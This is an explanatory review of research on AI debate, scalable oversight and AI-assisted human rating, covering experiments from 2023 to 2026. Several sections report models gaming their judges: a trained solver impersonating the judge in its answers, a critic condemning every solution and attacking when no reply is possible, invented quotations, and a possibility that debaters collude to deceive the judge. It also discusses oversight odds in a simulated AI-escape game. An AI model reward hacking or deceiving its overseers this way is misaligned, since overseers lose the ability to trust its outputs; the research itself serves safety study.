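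In the open protocols, where the consultant chose which answer to defend, judges caught its wrong answers less often than when experimenters had assigned them. This is probably because the model's own mistakes are on harder questions, whereas experimenters assign wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. Tests with assigned sides may therefore overestimate how well judges would catch a model's genuine errors.

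### Stronger debaters and longer debates

For debate to keep working as AI improves, better debaters should lead to better verdicts. To test this, Kenton and colleagues made five debaters of different strengths from their four models, had them write opening arguments against one another, and asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to judge. They gave each debater an Elo rating, a score used in chess to predict how often one player beats another.

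All five debaters won more often when they argued for the right answer. Judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, mostly on the extractive tasks. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and made little difference to the judge's accuracy, perhaps because the judge could rely on its own view of the question. Unlike in Khan's experiments, the advantage of arguing for the right answer didn't clearly grow with the debater's strength. In the NeurIPS version, Kenton and colleagues say that it grew only on the extractive tasks.

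The team also tried several changes to the protocol, and hardly any of them mattered. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect. It also didn't matter whether the debaters wrote at the same time or in turn. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't consistently help, and asking it to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made it less accurate. The team suspected that weak judges that reasoned for themselves took less notice of the debaters' better reasoning. Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page, and did so more in debate than in the other protocols.

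The result about rounds is the most troubling for the theory of debate, which relies on successive replies to narrow the dispute. If one round works as well as three, the extra replies aren't helping the judge, which might be benefiting only from hearing a case for each side.

### Two reasons for hope

Kenton and colleagues said they remained optimistic, and gave two main reasons.

One possible explanation for the weak results is that the team tested debate without training the models to do it. The theorems describe debaters who have already learned their best strategies, and models following a prompt probably aren't playing them. That explanation is fair, but it doesn't make a good result more likely, because training would improve the dishonest debater as well as the honest one. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever copy had to lie.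 As a substitute for training, the team had the debater write four arguments and use the most persuasive. This seemed to raise the debaters' ratings without making the judge significantly more accurate, which the team called a mildly negative sign. Experiments that train the debaters are better evidence.

The other reason was that developers select and tune models partly on how well they answer questions directly, and rarely ask them to judge who won an argument. The comparison with direct answering might therefore be unfair to debate, and some training in judging might correct this.

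Better evidence for this comes from the team's reading of 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were on PrOntoQA, where the debaters argue about a chain of logical steps. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical mistake, often when the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In such cases, the debate had given the judge the right argument, and the judge failed to use it.

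The 12 failures on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In two cases the honest debater argued badly, in two the judge considered only part of the question, and in one the judge made a logical error. The last question needed outside information that nobody could verify. Better judges might have avoided some of these failures, but they couldn't have supplied missing information or made an ambiguous question clear. The six worked examples didn't help either, which suggests that judges may not be easy to improve, though fine-tuning could teach a judge more than six examples can.

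So the experiment did not settle whether debate had failed or the judge models of early 2024 were bad at using it. It also used models such as GPT-3.5 in place of the human overseer throughout, and the team regarded it as a key uncertainty whether people could follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman AI.

### Measuring the capability gap

With four judges and one main debater, the team couldn't say much about how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap between judge and debater grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and played many models against one another in both roles. If the overseer's Elo rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

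p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected extra ability to make no difference until a model could play the game at all, then to improve its play steadily, and finally to stop mattering once it played as well as possible, as happens in noughts and crosses.

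Their debate game followed DeepMind's design. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. They expected debaters' success to stay flat, because each debater faces another and their extra skill tends to cancel out. Results on QuALITY and PrOntoQA were similar, while on BoolQ extra ability hardly helped either role. The debate results are encouraging compared with those from another of their games, in which one model hides a malicious flaw in a program and the other looks for it, because extra ability in that game helped the attacker more than the overseer.

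They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link must hold. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time. Shorter steps are easier, but there are more of them, so there is a best number of steps for each game. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

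| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

Overseers succeed far more often in Debate than in the other three games, but much of that lead may come from the game's format. A judge who picks between two answers at random is right half the time, while a careless overseer has no such advantage in the other games. In all four games, the overseer's chance of success falls further as the capability gap grows. The estimates also depend on straight lines fitted to models from 2024 and early 2025, and on debaters who really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

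A general rating also can't show whether the stronger model is better specifically at what the judge needs help with, and newer experiments suggest that this matters a lot.

### Newer models on code and logic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) hid nothing from the judge and compared debate with open consultancy, a fairer baseline than DeepMind's assigned consultancy. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In open consultancy, the judge read the proposer's defence of the solution. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic, another copy of the strong model, which could agree or disagree.

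They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had independently checked the solution.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checks for itself: consultancy, debate |
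|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

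The gains were large for three pairs and absent for two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy, but the gain was still significant.

In all five pairs, the strong model was better at solving the problems than the judge, so a general difference in ability doesn't explain the results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both just reflect more capable models.

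*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each outcome. One programming problem is to build a tree (a branching diagram) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The total is always at least 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. The judge in consultancy tried the sample inputs, saw them work and approved the program. In debate, the critic gave the correct minimum and a case that would fail. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program.

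In the other example, the program gave the wrong answer for n = 0, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, included n = 0 in a table of checks and falsely claimed that the program treated this case separately. It dismissed a correct objection with high confidence, much as Gemini Pro 1.5 had done with the logic puzzles in 2024.

These results support DeepMind's suspicion that the judges were part of the problem. The more capable judges of 2026 used correct objections, although nobody had trained them specifically to judge debates. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions that judges in consultancy had accepted, which fits the 2024 finding about open debate. Adding a second independent consultant to the programming tasks didn't close the gap, so the critic's benefit didn't come only from extra computation.

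These results are weaker evidence for debate as a safeguard against deception. Where debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge was in effect adopting the critic's opinion, and a developer could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. A judge is needed because the critic might be dishonest. But no critic had instructions to mislead, so the experiment didn't test whether the judges' checking would have protected them from a clever false objection.

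The exchange between the two sides also made little difference. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening message, the verdicts in the three successful pairs agreed with those from full debates 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues suggest that one answer, one independent critique and one verdict may be enough for labelling answers. This agrees with the 2024 results from Khan and DeepMind. Inference-only tests have so far mostly shown the value of a critique, with little evidence that the longer exchanges that distinguish debate from critique add to it. Rebuttals could still matter once training gives debaters a reason to use them well, a possibility that Elasky and colleagues leave open.

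### People and models as judges

DeepMind used models as judges partly to save money, and assumed they were reasonable stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested both people and models as judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. The study withheld no information from the judges, so any gaps in their knowledge were ones they already had.

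The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. For example, a person who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each of the 507 human participants chose between two specific claims, read the arguments and chose again.

| Judge | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
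|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% (p = 0.028) |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% (p = 1.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% (p = 0.044) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% (p = 0.068) |

(The model judges in this table had no instructions to adopt a false or true belief beforehand.)

People improved after a debate but not after a consultancy. Results for models were mixed, and debate gave them no comparable gain in most settings. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight, but that developers should be wary of fully automated versions with a weak AI as judge.

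The improvement among people is real progress from a poor starting point, but 57.6% is not impressive. The five human experiments averaged about a hundred participants each, and with a group that size, 57.6% isn't clearly distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over to a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase is no evidence of transfer.

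Combining several people's opinions worked better. Weighted voting raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When panels of similar models discussed the debate, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

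The contrast between people and models is harder to interpret than the paper's title implies. The two proprietary models in the table began at about 85%, so they already knew most of the answers and had much less to gain from a debate than people who began at 41%. The models were also closer in ability to the debaters. A fairer comparison would match people and models by how much they knew at the start. Still, Khan's human judges did better than the models under every protocol, by 12 percentage points in debate. DeepMind's 2024 results may therefore underestimate how much debate can help a person, but tests with only model judges can't establish whether they do.

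## Does training models to debate help the judge?

Debate was proposed as a training method, but tests with prompted models don't show whether judges do better or worse once debaters have been trained to win. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) rest their case for an AI's safety on four claims. The first is that the AI has become good at the debate game, which they need to establish before they can argue that good play implies honesty.

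### The training loop

In DeepMind's August 2026 paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model debates itself in two roles, Alice and Bob, which is called self-play. Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether her answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she earns a reward of 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses that earned more reward more likely, and the updated model plays the next debates.

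When a debate has several turns, it is hard to tell which one led to the verdict. DeepMind's team picks one turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed and has the model write several versions of the chosen one. The debate then continues from each version to a separate verdict, and the model learns only from the chosen turn.

After training, the developers keep Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob's job is to attack Alice's solution whether or not it is correct. In a companion blog post, the team compares him to a highly motivated defence attorney, though "prosecutor" would be closer. Bob may even lie, as long as the pressure improves Alice's answers.

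Training has to search an enormous number of strategies, using a reward that includes the judge's mistakes. It will therefore reinforce any trick that reliably fools the judge. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If the model already solves nearly every problem, it has little to learn, and if the judge can't follow the arguments at all, the verdicts are mostly noise.

### Two attempts with hidden stories

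In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Earlier debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on 1,586 questions with known answers. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

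This gain came from training the judge, because each figure averages over debaters of many strengths. Radhakrishnan found no strong sign that stronger debaters led to better verdicts. When one debater was stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side the stronger one defended.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters but kept the judge fixed. The debater was a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. They first fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches, the debate branched, and the debater learned to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. This method, a variant of direct preference optimisation,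 is simpler to run than full reinforcement learning.

By the end of training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions from the same training run, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward never depended on which answer was true. Training consultants in the same way raised the share of cases they won from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

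Arnesen and colleagues also varied what the judge read. These figures are averages over the whole course of training:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who may be defending either answer | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from the judge hearing both sides, and at most two points came from letting the debaters respond to each other. The judge was as accurate in one-turn debates as in two-turn debates. The debaters did learn to quote the story about twice as much, which helps only a judge who can't read it. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

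### From better verdicts to better answers

In an October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that these experiments showed debate could make a supervisor more accurate, but not that it could train models to give more accurate answers, which is its purpose. He thought that models weren't very good at debating or judging, and that debate might need as much investment as companies had put into RLHF. Human judges were not an easy alternative, since Rein reported mostly negative results in 2024 for non-programmers judging debates about code.

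Two groups trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026 and measured the accuracy of their answers. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who work outside DeepMind, used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for both debaters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. For comparison, they trained one model on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the correct answers. As they had hoped, debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the correct answers.

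Meanwhile, the judge got much worse. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final message, when the other side could no longer reply.

Solutions kept improving even under such a judge, which is possible because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. Even if the judge rejects most attempts, the model learns to prefer correct ones as long as the judge accepts them slightly more often than incorrect ones. Wells and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the result, because they show a single random seed and had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic. When they used the Qwen model itself as the judge, it could already classify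 almost all the solutions correctly, and there was no longer a clear difference between the methods.

To explore such problems with less compute than a training run, researchers can generate several arguments and keep the one that the judge rates highest. Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that choosing from ten samples raised accuracy by 20–40% and, in some cases, revealed tricks that fool the judge. This can help researchers reject a bad protocol before training with it, but it can't reveal strategies that the original model would almost never try, which reinforcement learning can reach gradually.

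### DeepMind's experiment

DeepMind's team discussed some of its debate work at a workshop in March 2026, according to FAR.AI's report *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), but had still not published it in July. Zachary Kenton spoke about helping human supervision keep pace with more capable AI, and his colleague Rory Greig presented the finding that debate could reduce reward hacking, also called specification gaming. The full paper came out in August.

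The team expects current models to supply the reward for training the next generation. Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, and a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far too long for people to rate quickly. In the blog post, the team has people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. Its main worry is that mistakes in the reward could have wider effects. For example, a coding agent rewarded for altering the tests might learn that the ends justify the means and act that way elsewhere.

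Kenton and his co-authors trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used mathematics problems so that they could measure accuracy, but withheld the correct answers from the debate training. The baseline was RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge reads only Alice's solution. On problems outside the training set, the results were:

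| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays close to the peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate produced a two-point gain, recovering about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The team considers this gain less important than what happened as training continued. On a task without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that remains safe if they train for too long.

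Debate training helped the judge mainly by preventing a decline that occurred in the baseline. There, Alice began to insert comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less closely related to the truth. Under debate, that relationship lasted much longer, and Alice didn't develop the same tricks, although she still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

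The team thinks such tricks spread quickly because one trick can work on every problem, whereas mathematical skill has to be adapted to each problem. Other remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice set out her work in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

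The evidence that debate reached a higher peak is weaker than the 99.87% probability the team calculated. The team acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The team also had only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct answers.

Some of the delay in hacking could also come from slower training rather than from Bob's criticism. For debate, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them tested these slower settings. Slower training is probably not the whole explanation, since Alice learned more mathematics under debate than the baseline ever did, but a baseline with the same settings would help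 separate its effect from that of Bob's criticism.

### What Bob learned

The team first instructed Bob to be an "honest broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because he earned reward only when Alice lost. He found real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. He ended up behaving the same way when the team openly told him to attack her solution.

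With no limit on the length of his critiques, Bob wrote more and more, won almost every debate and caused Alice's accuracy to collapse. The team had to restrict him to between 50 and 150 words, and believes that without some such limit, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default. The limit may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error to the judge. At the March workshop, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute likewise reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

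The judge was also hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate test, the team gave Bob the correct verdicts during training. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. DeepMind's 2024 judges had similarly ignored correct objections. The team suspects that the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn much from, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

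Another experiment provides the best evidence so far that a rebuttal can help. The team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A critique then improved the judge's accuracy, and a rebuttal from Alice raised it further, almost to the level that the normal judge reached with a critique alone. The rebuttal had added nothing for the normal judge. These results fit the idea that longer exchanges matter most when the judge can't work out the answer independently. The transcripts are less encouraging, because Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she answered in capital letters and accused him of bad faith.

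The team also told Alice to give wrong answers, to see whether training would overcome the instruction. It did, with or without Bob, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since an instruction to mislead doesn't give a model a lasting goal of its own.

### What outsiders can conclude

DeepMind's result is good evidence that a critic can protect a weaker judge during training on competition mathematics. Wells and colleagues also found that debate improved the answers, but it made their judge worse. DeepMind's team attributes the difference partly to their easier problems, which the Qwen model could mostly solve before training. Word limits may matter too, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

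Outsiders can't repeat DeepMind's experiment exactly, because the problems and training algorithm it used are proprietary. They also can't tell how representative it is of the team's work on debate. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team was working on "various flavors of debate", but the August paper covers only debates that consist of a solution followed by one or two replies.

The judge was also only modestly less capable than Alice. It could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself, compared with Alice's peak of 74.7%, so it was often checking work it could have done. Because it had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem after Bob exposed a faulty step, to find out whether Alice's answer was right. In those cases, debate saves the judge less work than it is supposed to.

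The experiment doesn't show what would happen on tasks without a checkable answer, such as questions of taste or open-ended research, where a plausible argument may be harder to distinguish from a sound one. The team plans to study these tasks next. It suggests training with small models and then using a more powerful judge, which isn't involved in the training, in place of known correct answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge but would miss any that fool both.

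## How should AI help human raters?

DeepMind's 2026 debate training replaced the human judge with a model. Other researchers at the company have kept people as judges and studied how AI can help them. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues introduced this work in a December 2024 post. They start from the premise that people and AI raters make different mistakes, so a good combination could be more accurate than either. One way to combine them is hybridisation, in which people and AI rate separately and a rule determines whose rating to keep. The other is rater assistance, in which people see AI output, such as evidence or a verdict, while deciding.

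Neither is sure to work. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People found it especially hard to improve the result when the AI alone did better than they did.

### Checking Gemini's sentences

The main study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and the team treated their majority verdict as the right answer.

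The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave an overall verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that produced that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the AI would rate the sentence accurate with 61% confidence.

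The human raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The team screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. They could search the web. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of about five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote.) The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, so the raters were supervising a system that was more accurate than they were.

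### Sending people only the uncertain cases

The team kept the AI's rating whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority vote for the rest. This raised accuracy to 89.3%. The published percentages show where the gain comes from:

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right | Hybrid right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | Not used | 1,513 |
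| 62% or lower | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | | 1,713 (89.3%) |

People corrected a net 31 sentences, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.012). This figure probably overstates the gain slightly, because the team picked the threshold using the same sentences on which it measured the result. Still, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

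The larger limitation is that the AI made about 236 mistakes and was confident in 125 of them. Only the AI's rating counted on those 125 sentences, so better human raters wouldn't have helped. Hybridisation worked here because the AI's runs tended to give different answers when it was wrong. If a misconception had appeared in every run, human ratings wouldn't have corrected it.

### Nine versions of one fact-check

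On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were better than the AI. Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, each with different raters, to test whether the AI's work could still help people. Nine tested a form of assistance, and the tenth was an unassisted baseline.

All the assistance came from the AI's fact-checks, but the team varied how much of them each group saw. One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the quotations the AI had picked out as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a one-round debate, which consisted of two full fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts.

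These are the accuracies of individual raters on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
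| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

Evidence without a verdict was the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. The p-value was 0.023, but with nine comparisons there was a nearly 20% chance that at least one would do this well by luck. Most of the other forms also weren't significantly worse than evidence alone. The finding about cases where the AI was wrong is stronger.

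### Why the verdict misled people

Jain and colleagues say that raters over-rely on the AI if they do worse with it than without it on sentences it gets wrong. Raters over-relied when they saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning, its confidence or both. Seeing the verdict alone did not make them do significantly worse on those sentences.

When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did very well if the AI was right and worse than chance if it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy showed little sign of harm. The display would have looked like excellent assistance if the team had tested it on sentences where the AI was nearly always right. But under hybridisation, people receive the sentences on which the AI's verdict is most likely to be wrong, which is where a persuasive verdict does the most damage.

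The raters had on-screen warnings that the AI's work could be misleading. Earlier research suggests why these weren't enough. Explanations can make an AI seem more competent than it is, and checking them takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom the DeepMind team cites, argue that people defer to the AI when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Raters can't simply defer when they're given quotations without a conclusion, because they still have to decide what the quotations prove. Raters who saw the evidence did spend much longer on each sentence than unassisted raters.

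The team offered some raters an extra hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With this bonus, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus, which suggests that lack of effort was not the whole problem. The bonus also shrank the benefit of evidence until it was no longer significant, an early sign that better raters might not need it.

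Debate didn't make raters over-rely on the AI, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. This wasn't a strong test of debate, because the AI hadn't been trained to argue both sides and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display. Many may have stopped reading.

### Where the 91.3% comes from

The study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from combining the AI's confident ratings with the majority vote of people who saw search results and evidence. The figure for unassisted people was 89.3%, but it came from a different round of raters, so the two-point difference may not be due to the evidence.

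The 89.3% figure was calculated with ratings from the first round. The second round, which compared the ten conditions, had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the team reran the evidence condition and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. These raters must have been right on about 85% of the uncertain sentences to bring the total to 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from their experience, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

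A third round had its own unassisted group, which makes for a much fairer comparison:

| What third-round raters saw | Accuracy of the hybrid |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

The advantage of evidence had shrunk to about four sentences out of 1,918. Using other thresholds made little difference to this advantage. The best result with evidence was 90.7%, compared with 90.4% without it.

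The change came from the unassisted raters, whose individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% in the third. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, so the fullest display now made people significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues think the raters had improved with practice, both on this task and on fact-checking for other teams. Better raters may also have been more likely to come back, in which case practice explains only part of the rise.

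Either explanation is a problem for any fixed protocol. A developer that adopted the evidence display after the second round would, by the third, have been paying people to spend longer on each sentence for almost no gain in accuracy. The fullest display would have made its ratings worse, and the developer could have discovered this only by keeping a group of unassisted raters and comparing both groups' ratings with known answers. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever the raters or the AI changed. The team points out that this will get harder, because known answers come from experts and AI may come to outperform them too.

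Hybridisation held up better. In the third round, people still beat the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, with or without help.

### Avoiding bias or correcting for it

DeepMind's 2025 plan treats problems like over-reliance as part of a wider problem of human bias. Shah and colleagues write that, besides favoring long or agreeable answers, raters may give too much weight to whatever they read first or last, tend to agree with any statement put to them, or care too little about distant consequences. Biases that hardly matter today could become important as the work gets harder.

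Shah and colleagues propose two responses to bias. Developers can avoid situations in which bias is extreme, as the team did by hiding the AI's verdict. Or they can model how biased people behave and "invert" the model, working backwards from a rating to the truth.

The fact-checking results show how inversion could work. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict agreed with it about 86% of the time when it was right and 55% of the time when it was wrong. On the uncertain sentences, the AI had a 60.5% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, a rater's agreement raises that chance only to about 71%, while disagreement lowers it to about 32%. A developer who knew these rates would therefore give much more weight to disagreement than to agreement.

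But the developer can learn the rates only from sentences with known answers, and the rates would shift as the raters gained experience, so the correction could go out of date just as the display did. Shah and colleagues describe learning a full model of human bias as ambitious, and neither they nor Jain and colleagues report testing one on real raters.

Hiding the verdict looks more practical, and an independent study gives it some indirect support. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people an AI's answers and let them research the questions online. The research made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. DeepMind's raters had also read evidence from the web, but they did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. The results may differ because Recchia's participants already had an answer in mind and read what they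 found as confirmation.

In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a language model whose initial answers were right exactly 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. After the discussion, their own answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to always accept the model's initial answers. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall benefit wasn't significant. DeepMind's debate condition likewise reduced deference without improving overall accuracy.

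Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman's team, in which people using a chatbot had done better than either people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so the experiment gives less support than it seemed to for the idea that people can supervise a model by questioning it.

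### Is fact-checking too easy a test?

Amplified oversight is supposed to prepare for work that people can't check, but here the trained fact-checkers could check sentences with a search engine. The recruited raters mostly needed more time, care or practice. The study may therefore show how to get better work from inexperienced raters, but little about how to supervise a system more capable than any person.

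Bridgers explained in her 2024 talk why the team had chosen the task. False statements are a safety problem in products people already use, and raters already find them hard to catch. Factual questions also have more objective answers than questions of preference, so researchers can tell whether a method works.

This is a good defence of starting with fact-checking, but it doesn't show that people will still have something to add when the AI is better. The study's gain came from less than 15% of the sentences, and its AI rater was built on a 2024 model. Two follow-up studies, both led by Rishub Jain, have tried newer models and a wider range of tasks. Jain has since left DeepMind to co-found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on combining human and AI judgement.

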